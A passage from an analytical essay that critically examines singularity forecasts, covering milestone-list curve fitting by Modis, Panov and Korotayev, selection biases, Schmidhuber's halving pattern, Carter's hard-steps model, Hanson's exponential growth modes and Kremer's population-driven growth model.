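Bellina and colleagues also object to treating the milestone and population curves as products of one process. The number of people follows a hyperbola in the population equation, but in the milestone equation it is the rate of new milestones that does, so the number of milestones grows much more slowly, as a logarithm. Their model of milestones uses combinations of every size, while their model of population uses only pairs, because reproduction takes two people.

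Korotayev had noted the difference between a number and a rate himself, and he used work by Alexey Fomin to connect them. Fomin found that between successive biospheric revolutions in human history, the population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8. The intervals between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. If N is the population and n the number of revolutions so far, then N is proportional to αⁿ, and

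dn/dt = (1/ln α) × (growth rate of N)

When population follows a hyperbola, its growth rate is 1/(t* − t), so the rate of revolutions follows a hyperbola with the same singular date. The proposed cause is the feedback between population and invention.

This answers part of the objection, because two different quantities can follow related curves if one drives the other. But Fomin's figures cover only human history, and population cannot explain why the same curve fits the three billion years before animals existed. The pairs model is also unrealistic because it makes births depend on the number of possible couples, and people do not have more children just because they have more potential partners. At the present population, the model predicts an increase of about 120 million people a year, compared with the 75 million recorded in the early 2020s.

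Fomin's relation implies that the next biospheric revolution would come after the world's population had grown by another factor of 2.5 to 2.8. The population was about 5.4 billion in 1991, the date of Panov's last revolution, so it would have to reach between 13 and 15 billion. The United Nations projects a peak of 10.3 billion. If the relation still holds and the projection is right, there will be no further biospheric revolution this century. If AI proves to be such a revolution, the pace of these changes no longer depends on population in the way Fomin found.

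## Whether the milestone pattern comes from how the milestones are chosen

The milestones that Modis and Panov collected come faster and faster, at a rate inversely proportional to the time left before a date near the present. Korotayev considers this a law of evolution on Earth. But any list shows the same pattern if its compiler spreads the events evenly on a logarithmic scale of age, and people looking back from the present may well do that without noticing.

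### Even spacing on a logarithmic scale

Suppose that each event on a list is r times as old as the next, with ages counted back from a date t*. After an event of age x comes one of age x/r, so

interval = x − x/r = x(1 − 1/r)

The macrodevelopment rate is one divided by the interval:

rate = C/x, where C = r/(r − 1)

Since x = t* − t, this is Korotayev's hyperbola, C/(t* − t), with an exponent of exactly 1. The derivation uses no facts about biology or technology. For example, a woman who remembers events from 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago has a list with r = 2, so her rate of memorable events is 2/x, which becomes infinite today. If she makes a similar list in ten years, the date when the rate becomes infinite will be ten years later.

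The formula can be inverted to give r = C/(C − 1). Korotayev's constant for Modis's list, 2.054, gives r = 1.95. This is about right, because Modis's milestones, counted back from 2029, are on average 2.1 times as old as their successors. For Panov's list, Korotayev's constant of 1.886 gives r = 2.13, which is too low. Korotayev fitted that constant together with an exponent of 1.01, then rounded the exponent to 1 without changing the constant, and over billions of years the difference of 0.01 matters. Refitting the list with an exponent of 1 gives a C of about 1.67 and an r of 2.5, close to the factor of 2.67 that Panov found.

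Both equations therefore describe how the milestones are spaced. Modis has a milestone for roughly every doubling of age, and Panov has one for roughly every 2.5-fold increase.

### What an R² of 0.999 shows

Korotayev was also impressed by how closely the curves fit, with an R² of 0.999 for both lists. R² compares a curve's errors with the total spread of the data. The rates in Modis's list differ by a factor of more than a hundred million, so even large errors barely lower R².

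A random list shows how much of the fit comes free. Scatter 27 events over nine powers of ten in age, with the same chance of landing in each power of ten. In natural logarithms, the ages have a variance of about 36, and the errors around the hyperbola have a variance of about 1.1. This gives

R² ≈ 1 − 1.1/(36 + 1.1) ≈ 0.97

even though a typical rate misses the curve by a factor of nearly three.

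Milestones in Modis's list typically miss the pattern by only about 20 per cent, so they are spaced much more evenly than they would be by chance. Counted back from 2029, each milestone is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next. In a random list, that ratio would be below 1.5 for about four in ten neighbouring pairs and above 4 for about one in six.

Some of this evenness probably comes from the way Modis clustered his dates, because he merged events that lie close together. He combined printing, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method into one milestone. Anyone who merges nearby events and avoids long gaps will get a similar fit. If the ratios between successive ages vary at random between 1.5 and 4, R² is still about 0.998. The reported 0.999 is good evidence against a random scatter, but it could result from either a regular pattern in history or this way of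 choosing milestones.

### Why the singular date is so loose

Moving t* by twenty years changes the age of farming by 0.2 per cent but the age of the transistor by about a quarter, so only the latest milestones can help determine t*. The table shows how well a plain hyperbola fits Modis's list for different values of t*.

| Singular date | R² |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.9988 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 |
| 2045 | 0.9988 |
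| 2060 | 0.9987 |
| 2100 | 0.9981 |

Korotayev's 2029 fits best of these dates, but moving the date to 2100 lowers R² by less than 0.001. A standard test on the size of the errors is stricter and allows any date from about 2004 to the late 2050s at the 95 per cent level.

Panov's list has the same weakness, which explains why he got 2004 from it and Korotayev got 2027. Measuring ages from 2027 instead of 2004 adds 23 years to each milestone. This increases the age of farming by 0.2 per cent and that of printing by 5 per cent, but it increases the age of the information revolution of 1950 by 43 per cent and nearly triples the age of the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. The estimated date depends on how a method treats the last two or three entries, whose importance is the hardest to judge. Bellina and colleagues call a reliable estimate of the singular date "almost impossible".

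### Kelly's moving present

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" graph stops about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to 2005 and asked why the Singularity was still forty years away when the graph showed it as imminent.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, turned this into a general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the graph in 1800, he would have found a Singularity in 1800, and that the inventors of radio would have found one in their own day. Franklin died in 1790, but this doesn't affect the argument. Kelly concluded that the Singularity is a "phantom" that appears wherever an observer looks back along the curve.

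Modis's list partly supports this. Its milestones up to the Industrial Revolution fit a singular date of 1800 almost as well (R² of 0.9979) as one of 2029 (0.9985), though the stricter test on the errors favours 2029. But Modis chose those milestones two centuries after 1800. Someone working in 1800 would probably have included more events from the 1700s, which would move the best-fitting date towards 1800.

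Kelly overstates his case when he says that any log-log graph will show a singularity at the present. If great events happened once a century, the interval would be 100 years at every age, and the graph would be a flat line. The slope therefore comes from the events, not the axes. The axes do limit where the points can fall. The next event on a list must have happened before the present, so the interval after an event can't exceed the event's age, and every point must lie on or below the diagonal where the two are equal. The points will follow that diagonal closely unless the list has many old events close together.

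Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed with much of this. He wrote that the Singularity is not a point of infinite growth, and compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer can hardly see beyond. Smooth exponential growth can still transform the world once it reaches a high enough level. Few people noticed when the internet doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, but its doubling from 10 million to 20 million mattered to everyone.

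Kurzweil also called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", arguing that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear. He said the milestone graphs show only that change has accelerated. This objection doesn't affect his own date of 2045, which comes from computing prices, but it leaves Korotayev's date of 2029 without support, because Korotayev got it by fitting a line to this kind of graph and extending it.

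### Whose history the milestones follow

Even the weaker claim, that change has accelerated, depends on which events count. The biologist P. Z. Myers, who writes the blog *Pharyngula*, objected that Kurzweil treats mammals, primates and humans as steps towards the Singularity, although the ancestors of cows passed through similar divisions over most of his graph.

Modis's list is open to this criticism. Between 55 million and 100,000 years ago it includes the first primates, the first hominids, the first orangutan, the split between chimpanzees and humans, the first humans, *Homo sapiens* and "modern humans". These are successive branches leading to one species. A biologist could trace cattle through hoofed mammals, ruminants and the cattle family in the same way. Each step takes in a narrower group than the last, so the steps come closer together as they approach the living animal.

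Myers's objection works best against the biological milestones. Later milestones such as writing and steam engines need a different explanation, because they have no counterpart in the history of cows.

### Schmidhuber's halving pattern

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a pattern in human history alone. In his paper *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), he measured time in 80-year lifetimes, counting back from a limit he called Omega, at around 2040. Great changes seemed to fall 512 lifetimes before Omega, then 256, then 128, and so on, with errors of not much more than 10 per cent. The table converts some of his entries into dates.

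| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Schmidhuber's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Farming |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
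| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | Computers, spaceflight, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

This list has r = 2, so the derivation above gives a rate of exactly 2/x. Schmidhuber extended the list to 2020, when he expected many computers to have more raw power than a human brain, and to 2030. He asked whether self-improving machines would begin a runaway evolution at that later date.

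The entries fit partly because they are broad. The one for 1400 runs from the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century to the Reformation, which began in 1517. A 10 per cent error on 640 years allows only 1336 to 1464. Both ends of the entry fall outside that range, but an entry that wide will always contain something near the required date. The bow and arrow entry is also doubtful, because archaeologists have found stone points in South Africa, more than 60,000 years old, that probably tipped arrows.

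Schmidhuber told readers to be skeptical of his list. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see Omega, so he might have noticed the patterns that suited him and ignored others. He also suggested a more general cause, that perhaps both people and societies, in their history books, give equal memory to successive periods that get exponentially longer further back in time. The last forty years would get as many pages as the forty before them, and as many as the eighty before those, and so on. Important events would then always seem to come faster towards the present, which he thought might explain why there have always been prophets who said the end was near.

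His suggestion can be put as an equation:

recorded rate = actual rate × share of events that people still list

If great events happened at a constant rate, but the chance of listing one were inversely proportional to its age, the recorded rate would follow the same hyperbola. A milestone list gives only the product of the actual rate and the chance of listing, so it cannot show how much of the acceleration was real.

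A modest bias toward recent events would be enough to produce the pattern within recorded history. An event from 200 years ago would have to be ten times as likely to make the list as one from 2,000 years ago. But an event from the 1950s would have to be tens of millions of times as likely to make the list as one from around the origin of life. Many old rocks have been lost and microbes leave few fossils, but it seems unlikely that lost evidence and forgetting account for all of that difference. The growth of world population before the 1960s is also evidence of real acceleration, and it does not depend on anyone's list of events. So the bias probably exaggerates a real acceleration, by an amount nobody has measured.

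### Separate sources and shared habits

Korotayev answers doubts about the lists by saying that Modis and Panov worked independently. This rules out copying and makes one man's eccentric taste an unlikely explanation for the pattern, but both men, or their sources, could still have shared a habit in how they chose milestones.

Both counted back from about the year 2000, followed the line that leads to humans, and ended with events in their own lifetimes. Historians in Moscow and New York also have the same reasons to write more about the twentieth century than the twelfth. More documents survive from it, and readers care more about what shaped their own lives.

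The geological record adds another bias. Korotayev reprints Panov's descriptions of his transitions, and five in a row coincide with the start of a named geological era or period: the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic, Cenozoic, Neogene and Quaternary. The next few follow archaeologists' divisions of stone tools. Geologists divide recent time more finely. The Palaeozoic lasted about 290 million years and the Mesozoic about 185 million, while the Cenozoic has so far lasted 66 million. The boundaries mark real changes in the fossils, some of them mass extinctions, but how finely geologists divide time also depends on how much detail survives.

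Korotayev treats the differences between Modis's and Panov's lists as a strength, because they make it harder to attribute the lists' agreement to copying. He finds the match very weak from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven. But if two people looking for the greatest events in the history of life mostly chose different ones, it is hard to maintain that either found a natural sequence. Their lists agree on the spacing, but a shared way of looking back at history would produce that agreement.

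Lists made at other times would be a better test than lists made in other countries. If historians in 1500 and 1800 had made milestone lists and their curves also pointed to the twenty-first century, memory would be a poor explanation for the pattern. Kelly and Schmidhuber would be right if each curve instead pointed to the time when its list was made.

### Transitions chosen by a rule

Someone compiling a list of milestones can reduce the bias by deciding what counts before looking at the dates. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry did this for biology in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They looked for changes in how living things store and pass on information. In many of these changes, units that once reproduced separately could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. They found eight major transitions, which current estimates date roughly as follows.

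| Transition | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules enclosed in compartments | Before 3.5 billion years ago |
| Separate genes joined in chromosomes | Before 3.5 billion years ago |
| DNA and proteins take over from RNA | Before 3.5 billion years ago |
| Complex cells | About 2 billion years ago |
| Sexual reproduction | More than 1 billion years ago |
| Animals, plants and fungi | 1 billion to 600 million years ago |
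| Colonies with sterile castes, as in termites | About 150 million years ago |
| Human societies with language | Within the last few hundred thousand years |

The transitions on this list don't fit the hyperbola. Three came within the first billion years, and then perhaps a billion and a half years passed before the next. The earliest period should have been the slowest on Korotayev's curve. The later gaps tend to get shorter, but irregularly, and some of the dates are a matter of choice because many-celled bodies and insect colonies each evolved several times. The list also ends with language, so it leaves out the recent events, such as farming, printing and the computer, that put the singular date near the present.

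In two 2007 papers, the anthropologist Robert Aunger used a rule from physics to choose his milestones. A new period began whenever a system became able to use a larger flow of energy, developed structures to manage it, and settled into a new steady state. He treated cosmic history and Earth's history as separate eras. In the early universe, the intervals between major changes grew longer. Atomic nuclei formed within minutes of the Big Bang, atoms after about 380,000 years, and stars after roughly 100 million years. Someone who measured ages forward from the Big Bang on a logarithmic scale would conclude that change was slowing down.

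Milestones in Earth's history still come closer together over time if we select them by new uses of energy. Photosynthesis is billions of years old, the human use of fire hundreds of thousands, farming about ten thousand and the large-scale use of coal a few hundred. This is better evidence than a list of famous events, because energy use is measurable. Aunger still had to decide which new uses of energy were large enough to begin a period, and a microbiologist might add several early ones from bacterial chemistry.

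Another way to avoid picking milestones is to measure a single quantity. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) used the length of an organism's functional, non-repeated DNA. They plotted this length against the time when major groups of organisms appeared and found that it doubled about every 376 million years. This growth is exponential, so unlike Korotayev's hyperbola, it doesn't become infinite at a finite date.

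Sharov and Gordon mention signs that growth sped up slightly, since the largest genomes of bacteria took 756 million years to double and those of archaea, another group of simple cells, took 1,080 million. But the acceleration they expect comes from language, books and computers, which they count as further ways of processing information. Including these, they estimate that human "functional complexity" now doubles about every 20 years. The drop in doubling time from 376 million years to 20 years therefore depends on changing what they measure.

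Their extrapolation into the past also shows how unreliable such curves are. The line reaches a single unit of DNA 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion, which is more than twice the age of the Earth. They accept this date and propose that life arrived from space. Other biologists think early evolution ran faster because the first organisms had no competitors. If so, the line does not extend that far back, and life could have begun on Earth.

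### Hard steps and even spacing

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model in which the major steps of evolution should not accelerate. He wondered why intelligent life took a large part of the Sun's lifetime to appear, when evolution and the burning of a star have no obvious connection. He suggested that intelligence requires several hard steps, each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than the time available. On almost all planets, intelligence would never appear. Observers would exist only on the rare planets where every step happened in time, so they cannot treat their own history as typical.

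Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time T, and that a hard step has a small constant chance λ of happening each year. Because λT is much less than 1, the step is about equally likely to happen in any year of the period. If n such steps must happen in order, and all of them do, their dates behave like n random points on a line of length T, sorted from first to last. The average gap is then

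T/(n + 1)

The same average applies to the wait before the first step and to the habitable time left after the last. It doesn't depend on how hard each step is, as long as all of them are hard. With five steps and a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, the gaps average about 900 million years. That is close to common estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years.

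The model predicts even gaps between hard steps on an ordinary time scale, not a logarithmic one, so hard steps should not accelerate. It also allows for easy steps, which follow quickly once a hard step has made them possible. Farming, writing and engines could be a burst of easy steps that followed the evolution of human intelligence. Change would then have sped up only once, recently, and the previous four billion years could not be used to predict when the burst will end. However, with only about five hard steps, random variation in the gaps is large, and biologists can fit many different sets of events to the prediction.

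In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned whether hard steps exist. A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages since extinct. Or the first group to take it may have occupied the available niche and prevented others from following. Mills and colleagues suggest that the timing depended mainly on Earth's environment, and that each step could have come fairly soon after conditions allowed it. Animals, for example, need oxygen, and the atmosphere and oceans held too little of it for most of the planet's history. On this account, the gaps between biological milestones depend on how fast the oceans and atmosphere changed, so there is no reason to expect the milestones to be evenly spaced or to follow a hyperbola.

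## Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Milestone lists depend on which events their compilers choose. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, instead used estimates of world economic output. He interpreted them as showing a few long growth modes, periods of growth at a roughly constant exponential rate, separated by short transitions. If the pattern continues, another transition could come within about a century, and the world economy would then double every few weeks or months.

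Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) presented this as a model fitted to data. He explained it again for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

### Two million years of output in 54 numbers

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population, using a simple relation between population growth and output per person that seems to hold when people are poor. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced its three oldest population figures, which came from forty-year-old speculations, with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

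Hanson also included a growth mode from before the human economy, measured by brain size. The largest animal brain has doubled about every 34 million years, or 16 times, since animals became common 550 million years ago. He concedes that brain size is not obviously comparable to economic output.

### Two ways of combining the modes

Hanson first added exponential terms together:

Y(t) = Σ Aᵢ2^(t/Dᵢ)

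Here Y is world output, Dᵢ is the doubling time of mode i, and Aᵢ sets its level. The fastest term starts out tiny but eventually outgrows the rest, and the economy then grows at that term's rate. A sum of four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10 per cent and became infinite in 2004. But the sum has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only two or three, which gives the sum an advantage in fitting the data.

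One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious period of history. It seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

In this formula, x is the old mode's output and y is the new mode's. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ). If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very slow. Hanson's fit gave a = 2.4 for the transition to farming and a = 0.094 for the transition to industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry improved each other.

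The table gives the doubling times from his May 2000 revision of the paper and from the 2008 article.

| Mode | Sum of exponentials (2000) | CES (2000) | Article (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 900 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |

The two fits give different doubling times for industry because they differ on how far the industrial transition has gone. In the plain sum, the term with a 15-year doubling time became the largest in 1903. In the CES fit, industry overtakes the old economy only in 2020, so the doubling time of about 15 years that Hanson observed was partway through the transition to 6.3 years. Hanson prefers the CES fit, although its total squared error is only 8.5 per cent smaller.

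### Extrapolating to the next mode

Hanson forecasts a new mode by assuming that it will resemble the old ones in how much faster it grows than the mode before it and in how many doublings precede its start.

In the CES fit, foraging grew about 150 times as fast as brains had, farming about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next growth mode.

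The predicted date of the next transition depends on which doublings are counted. Hanson first counted how many times each mode had doubled world output. He then counted how many times each mode's own term doubled while it was the largest.

| If industry lasts as many doublings as | Date, counting world output | Date, counting the mode's own term |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1976 | 2067 |
| Foraging | 1996 | 2075 |
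| Brain growth | 2072 | 2120 |

Two of the six dates had already passed when Hanson calculated them. The first way of counting gives industry more than 9 doublings by 2000, compared with 7.6 for farming and 8.9 for foraging. His forecast of a transition within a century therefore depends on either the comparison with brains or the second way of counting.

The 2008 article gives a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, with the economy soon doubling in "a week to a month". But dividing its industrial doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The older figure of 6.3 years gives roughly a week to a month. The article also counts 10 industrial doublings so far and places the sixteenth around 2075, but six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098.

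### How far the forecast moves

The industrial doubling time affects the result twice, because it is both the starting point for the next speed-up and part of the measured size of the last one. If F is the doubling time of farming and D that of industry, the last speed-up was F/D. Repeating it gives

next doubling time = D ÷ (F/D) = D²/F

| Industrial doubling time | Speed-up from farming | Next doubling time |
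|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |
| 10 years | 91 times | 6 weeks |
| 15 years | 61 times | 3 months |
| 20 years | 45 times | 5 months |

The forecast date is just as sensitive. Keeping 2020 as the start of industrial dominance but using a doubling time of 15 years instead of 6.3 moves the forecasts of 2067 and 2075 to about 2132 and 2151. When Hanson refitted the CES model using only data up to 1900, the estimated start of industrial dominance moved to about 2060, which would delay every date in the table's last column by forty years. The doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years), and he concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than dates.

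Using the plain sum instead gives a much wider range of forecasts. Under it, growth sped up by factors of 267, 15 and 4 within human history, so the speed-ups no longer follow a regular hundredfold pattern. Hanson's possible doubling times for the next mode then range from about three weeks to four years, and his dates for it range from 1963 to 2162.

Hanson's forecasts also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he wrote that a transition to a doubling time between one month and four years was possible within about 50 years. In an essay from the same month, he argued from the supply of investment instead and put a fast mode roughly 150 years away. In the final paper, from December 2000, he discusses a doubling time in days but says the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a mode.

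### Machines in place of workers

Hanson looks for a cause that would affect the whole economy at once. An improvement in one sector soon meets diminishing returns, and familiar sectors such as farming and transport are each a small part of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of the capital used in manufacturing, which in 2008 made up less than a tenth of American output. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human labour in general would matter far more.

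In 2008 Hanson thought whole brain emulation was the best chance of building an intelligent machine within a century. Engineers would scan a human brain, model how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, and run the result on a computer. The original machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less.

Machines have replaced workers for centuries without such an explosion in growth. Hanson explains this by comparing jobs to land of different heights and machines to rising water. So far, machines have taken over a few jobs at a time, which usually made the remaining human work more valuable. But if most human jobs form a broad plateau, a small rise in the water would flood nearly all of them. Growth would then speed up because factories can make workers faster than parents can raise them, because computing gets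 cheaper faster than the economy grows, and because a larger computer industry would improve computers even faster.

The dates and the doubling time in weeks come from Hanson's historical fit and do not depend on his discussion of machines. The explanation of how an economy could grow that fast does depend on machines, or on some other cause as broad. Machines that merely match people at most mental work would be enough, without an intelligence explosion. Sandberg likewise finds extremely rapid growth likely once minds can be copied. The argument from machine labour could therefore hold even if the historical pattern fails, but it is not enough on its own to predict a date. Hanson's earlier model of such an economy gave doubling times of a year or so, or possibly much less.

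Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the transition would be sudden. Jones argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that still need people, which he calls weak links. For example, computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Brain emulation could automate all of these tasks at once, but today's AI systems, which are not copies of brains, may automate them one by one.

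### Sudden jumps without an infinity

Hyperbolic growth speeds up continuously, so a forecaster can watch the rate rise. In Hanson's model, the rate can stay level for a very long time before it jumps. Steady growth is therefore not evidence against an imminent jump, which also makes the model hard to refute.

The new mode should exist on a small scale before it dominates. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took a century to double. Someone looking for unusually fast growth in 1750 might have noticed the journals. The next mode would leave less time to notice it. By simple arithmetic, a sector that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows from a millionth of the economy to the size of the rest of the economy in 46 weeks. Hanson also simulated a transition as gradual, in CES terms, as the industrial one. In that simulation,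 growth first rises noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

A finite number of exponential growth modes can't reach infinity in finite time, but Roodman (2020) observes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that an endless series of ever-faster modes would. If each mode lasted eight doublings and grew 144 times as fast as the last, the mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks would last about 18 weeks, the next less than a day, and all later modes together only minutes. Hanson considers an infinite series unreasonable and expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

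### Testing the pattern

Human output has gone through only two transitions, or three counting the step from brain growth. Even if Hanson is right that each speed-up is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, a third speed-up has only a one in three chance of falling between the first two, and a fourth has a one in two chance of falling within the range of the first three. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any regular pattern.

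Data for the early modes are sparse, and Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* refers to "significant ignorance" about growth rates before modern times. The foraging mode is based on two figures from before 10,000 BC. An earlier draft of Hanson's paper, which the programmer Hal Finney discussed in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), used a different De Long series and split this period into two modes, with doubling times of 1.4 million and 130,000 years. The steady growth of the foraging mode therefore seems to depend heavily on which series Hanson used. Finney was alarmed that De Long had multiplied modern output by a "somewhat arbitrary" factor of four to account for better products since 1800. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts uses De Long's figures without that adjustment.

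Roodman objects that Hanson states no theory behind his sum, and that it implies every mode was already present two million years ago. Taken literally, the farming term falls below the output of a single person before about 24,000 BC. Hanson suggests that modes start when they do because a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, but his equations contain no such threshold.

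The industrial transition is also gradual, even in Hanson's preferred fit. With the parameter a at 0.094, the new mode's weight in the growth rate takes more than 400 years to rise from 10 per cent (about 1806) to 90 per cent (about 2234). Growth should therefore still be accelerating, and the forecasts for 2067 and 2075 put the next mode in the middle of this transition.

World output since 2000 counts against the CES fit, which implies a 2.7-fold rise between 2000 and 2019. Roodman reports that output doubled, and allowing for better products at De Long's average rate raises the actual figure to about 2.3-fold. The simpler model, a plain sum with a 15-year doubling time and no regular hundredfold jump, implies a 2.4-fold rise. The plain sum also did better in Hanson's own test on data up to 1900. It predicted a 35-fold rise over the twentieth century and the CES model predicted 22-fold,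 while De Long's series shows 37-fold.

### Hanson's replies and later statements

Hanson answers readers who find such growth preposterous by saying that a forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. He grants that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but thinks it is also foolish to ignore them. The published article begins by saying that he "expects" an upheaval. Hanson complained mildly about his editors on his blog, writing that his last draft had said only that one "may" come.

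Hanson's later forecast is less specific. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a post in which he restated his views on AI, quotes him as expecting a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". It would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. That rate fits a 15-year industrial doubling time better than the "week to a month" of 2008 did, and the new forecast allows far more time before the transition. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu say that Hanson also likes to extrapolate from the share of the economy that AI has automated so far. Because that share is very small, the trend gives something like centuries until full automation, a conclusion they disagree with.

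Economists who argue about AI and growth today mostly discuss much smaller changes. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) calls growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and makes no claim about 2080 or 2100. At 10 per cent, output doubles in a little over seven years. Hanson's CES fit reaches that rate around 2200 without a new mode.

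## World output as a hyperbola, from Kremer to Roodman

Hanson treats farming and industry as separate jumps to faster exponential growth. Other economists draw one smooth curve through the whole record and argue that the economy has grown faster because it has grown larger. Unlike the compilers of milestones, they explain the long acceleration with a mechanism that economists also use to explain ordinary growth. The same mechanism accounts for the end of the acceleration in the twentieth century, and some economists think AI could start the acceleration again.

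### More people and more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the mechanism from two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus. When income rises above a certain level, population grows until income falls back again, so better technology leads to more people and not to richer ones. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = Ap^α

where A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is then Ap^(α−1). For it to stay constant, the population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

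Kremer's other assumption concerns ideas. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but any number can use the idea of a plough, and inventing it costs the same however many do. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. With g as research productivity per person,

(dA/dt)/A = gp

The growth rate of population is 1/(1 − α) times this, so

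dp/dt = kp², with k = g/(1 − α)

This is the plain hyperbola. Von Foerster and his co-authors had based nearly the same equation on a loose idea about cooperation, while Kremer derived his from standard economics.

Kremer tested the equation on world population estimates from 1 million BC to 1990. The growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each extra billion people, and was close to zero when extrapolated to a population of zero, as the equation requires. With his coefficient, a population that starts at the 3.0 billion of 1960 becomes infinite in about 2023.

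Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. Larger regions held more people, so they should have invented more by the time European ships reconnected them.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
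| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone tools |
| Flinders Island | Smallest | 0 | Inhabitants died out |

If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the five regions falling in exactly this order would be 1 in 120. But larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of having more inventors. The equation predicts the regions' order better than their population densities. With g set to match the Old World, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the recorded density.

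Later tests have given mixed results. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* reports that islands with fewer people had simpler tools around the time of early European contact, but notes that two earlier studies of continental populations found no such link. Those studies lacked data on contact between groups, and a small group can borrow its neighbours' inventions. The effect of population on invention therefore seems real, but Kremer's assumption that it is exactly proportional has much less support.

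### The idea production function

Kremer's research equation has a problem with recent history. The world's population doubled between 1950 and 1990, so technology should have been improving twice as fast by the end, and it was not. The economist Charles Jones had already proposed a more flexible equation, now known as the idea production function. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write it as

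dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

where E is research effort. The constant λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The constant β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, E^λ/A^β. More research effort raises this rate, while past progress lowers it if β is positive. Kremer's simple equation is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0.

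The long-run outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β and on m, the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1 per cent.

| Research effort | Growth of technology when β is positive |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | Fades towards zero |
| Grows at a steady rate n | Settles at rn |
| Rises as A^m | Explodes if rm is greater than 1 |

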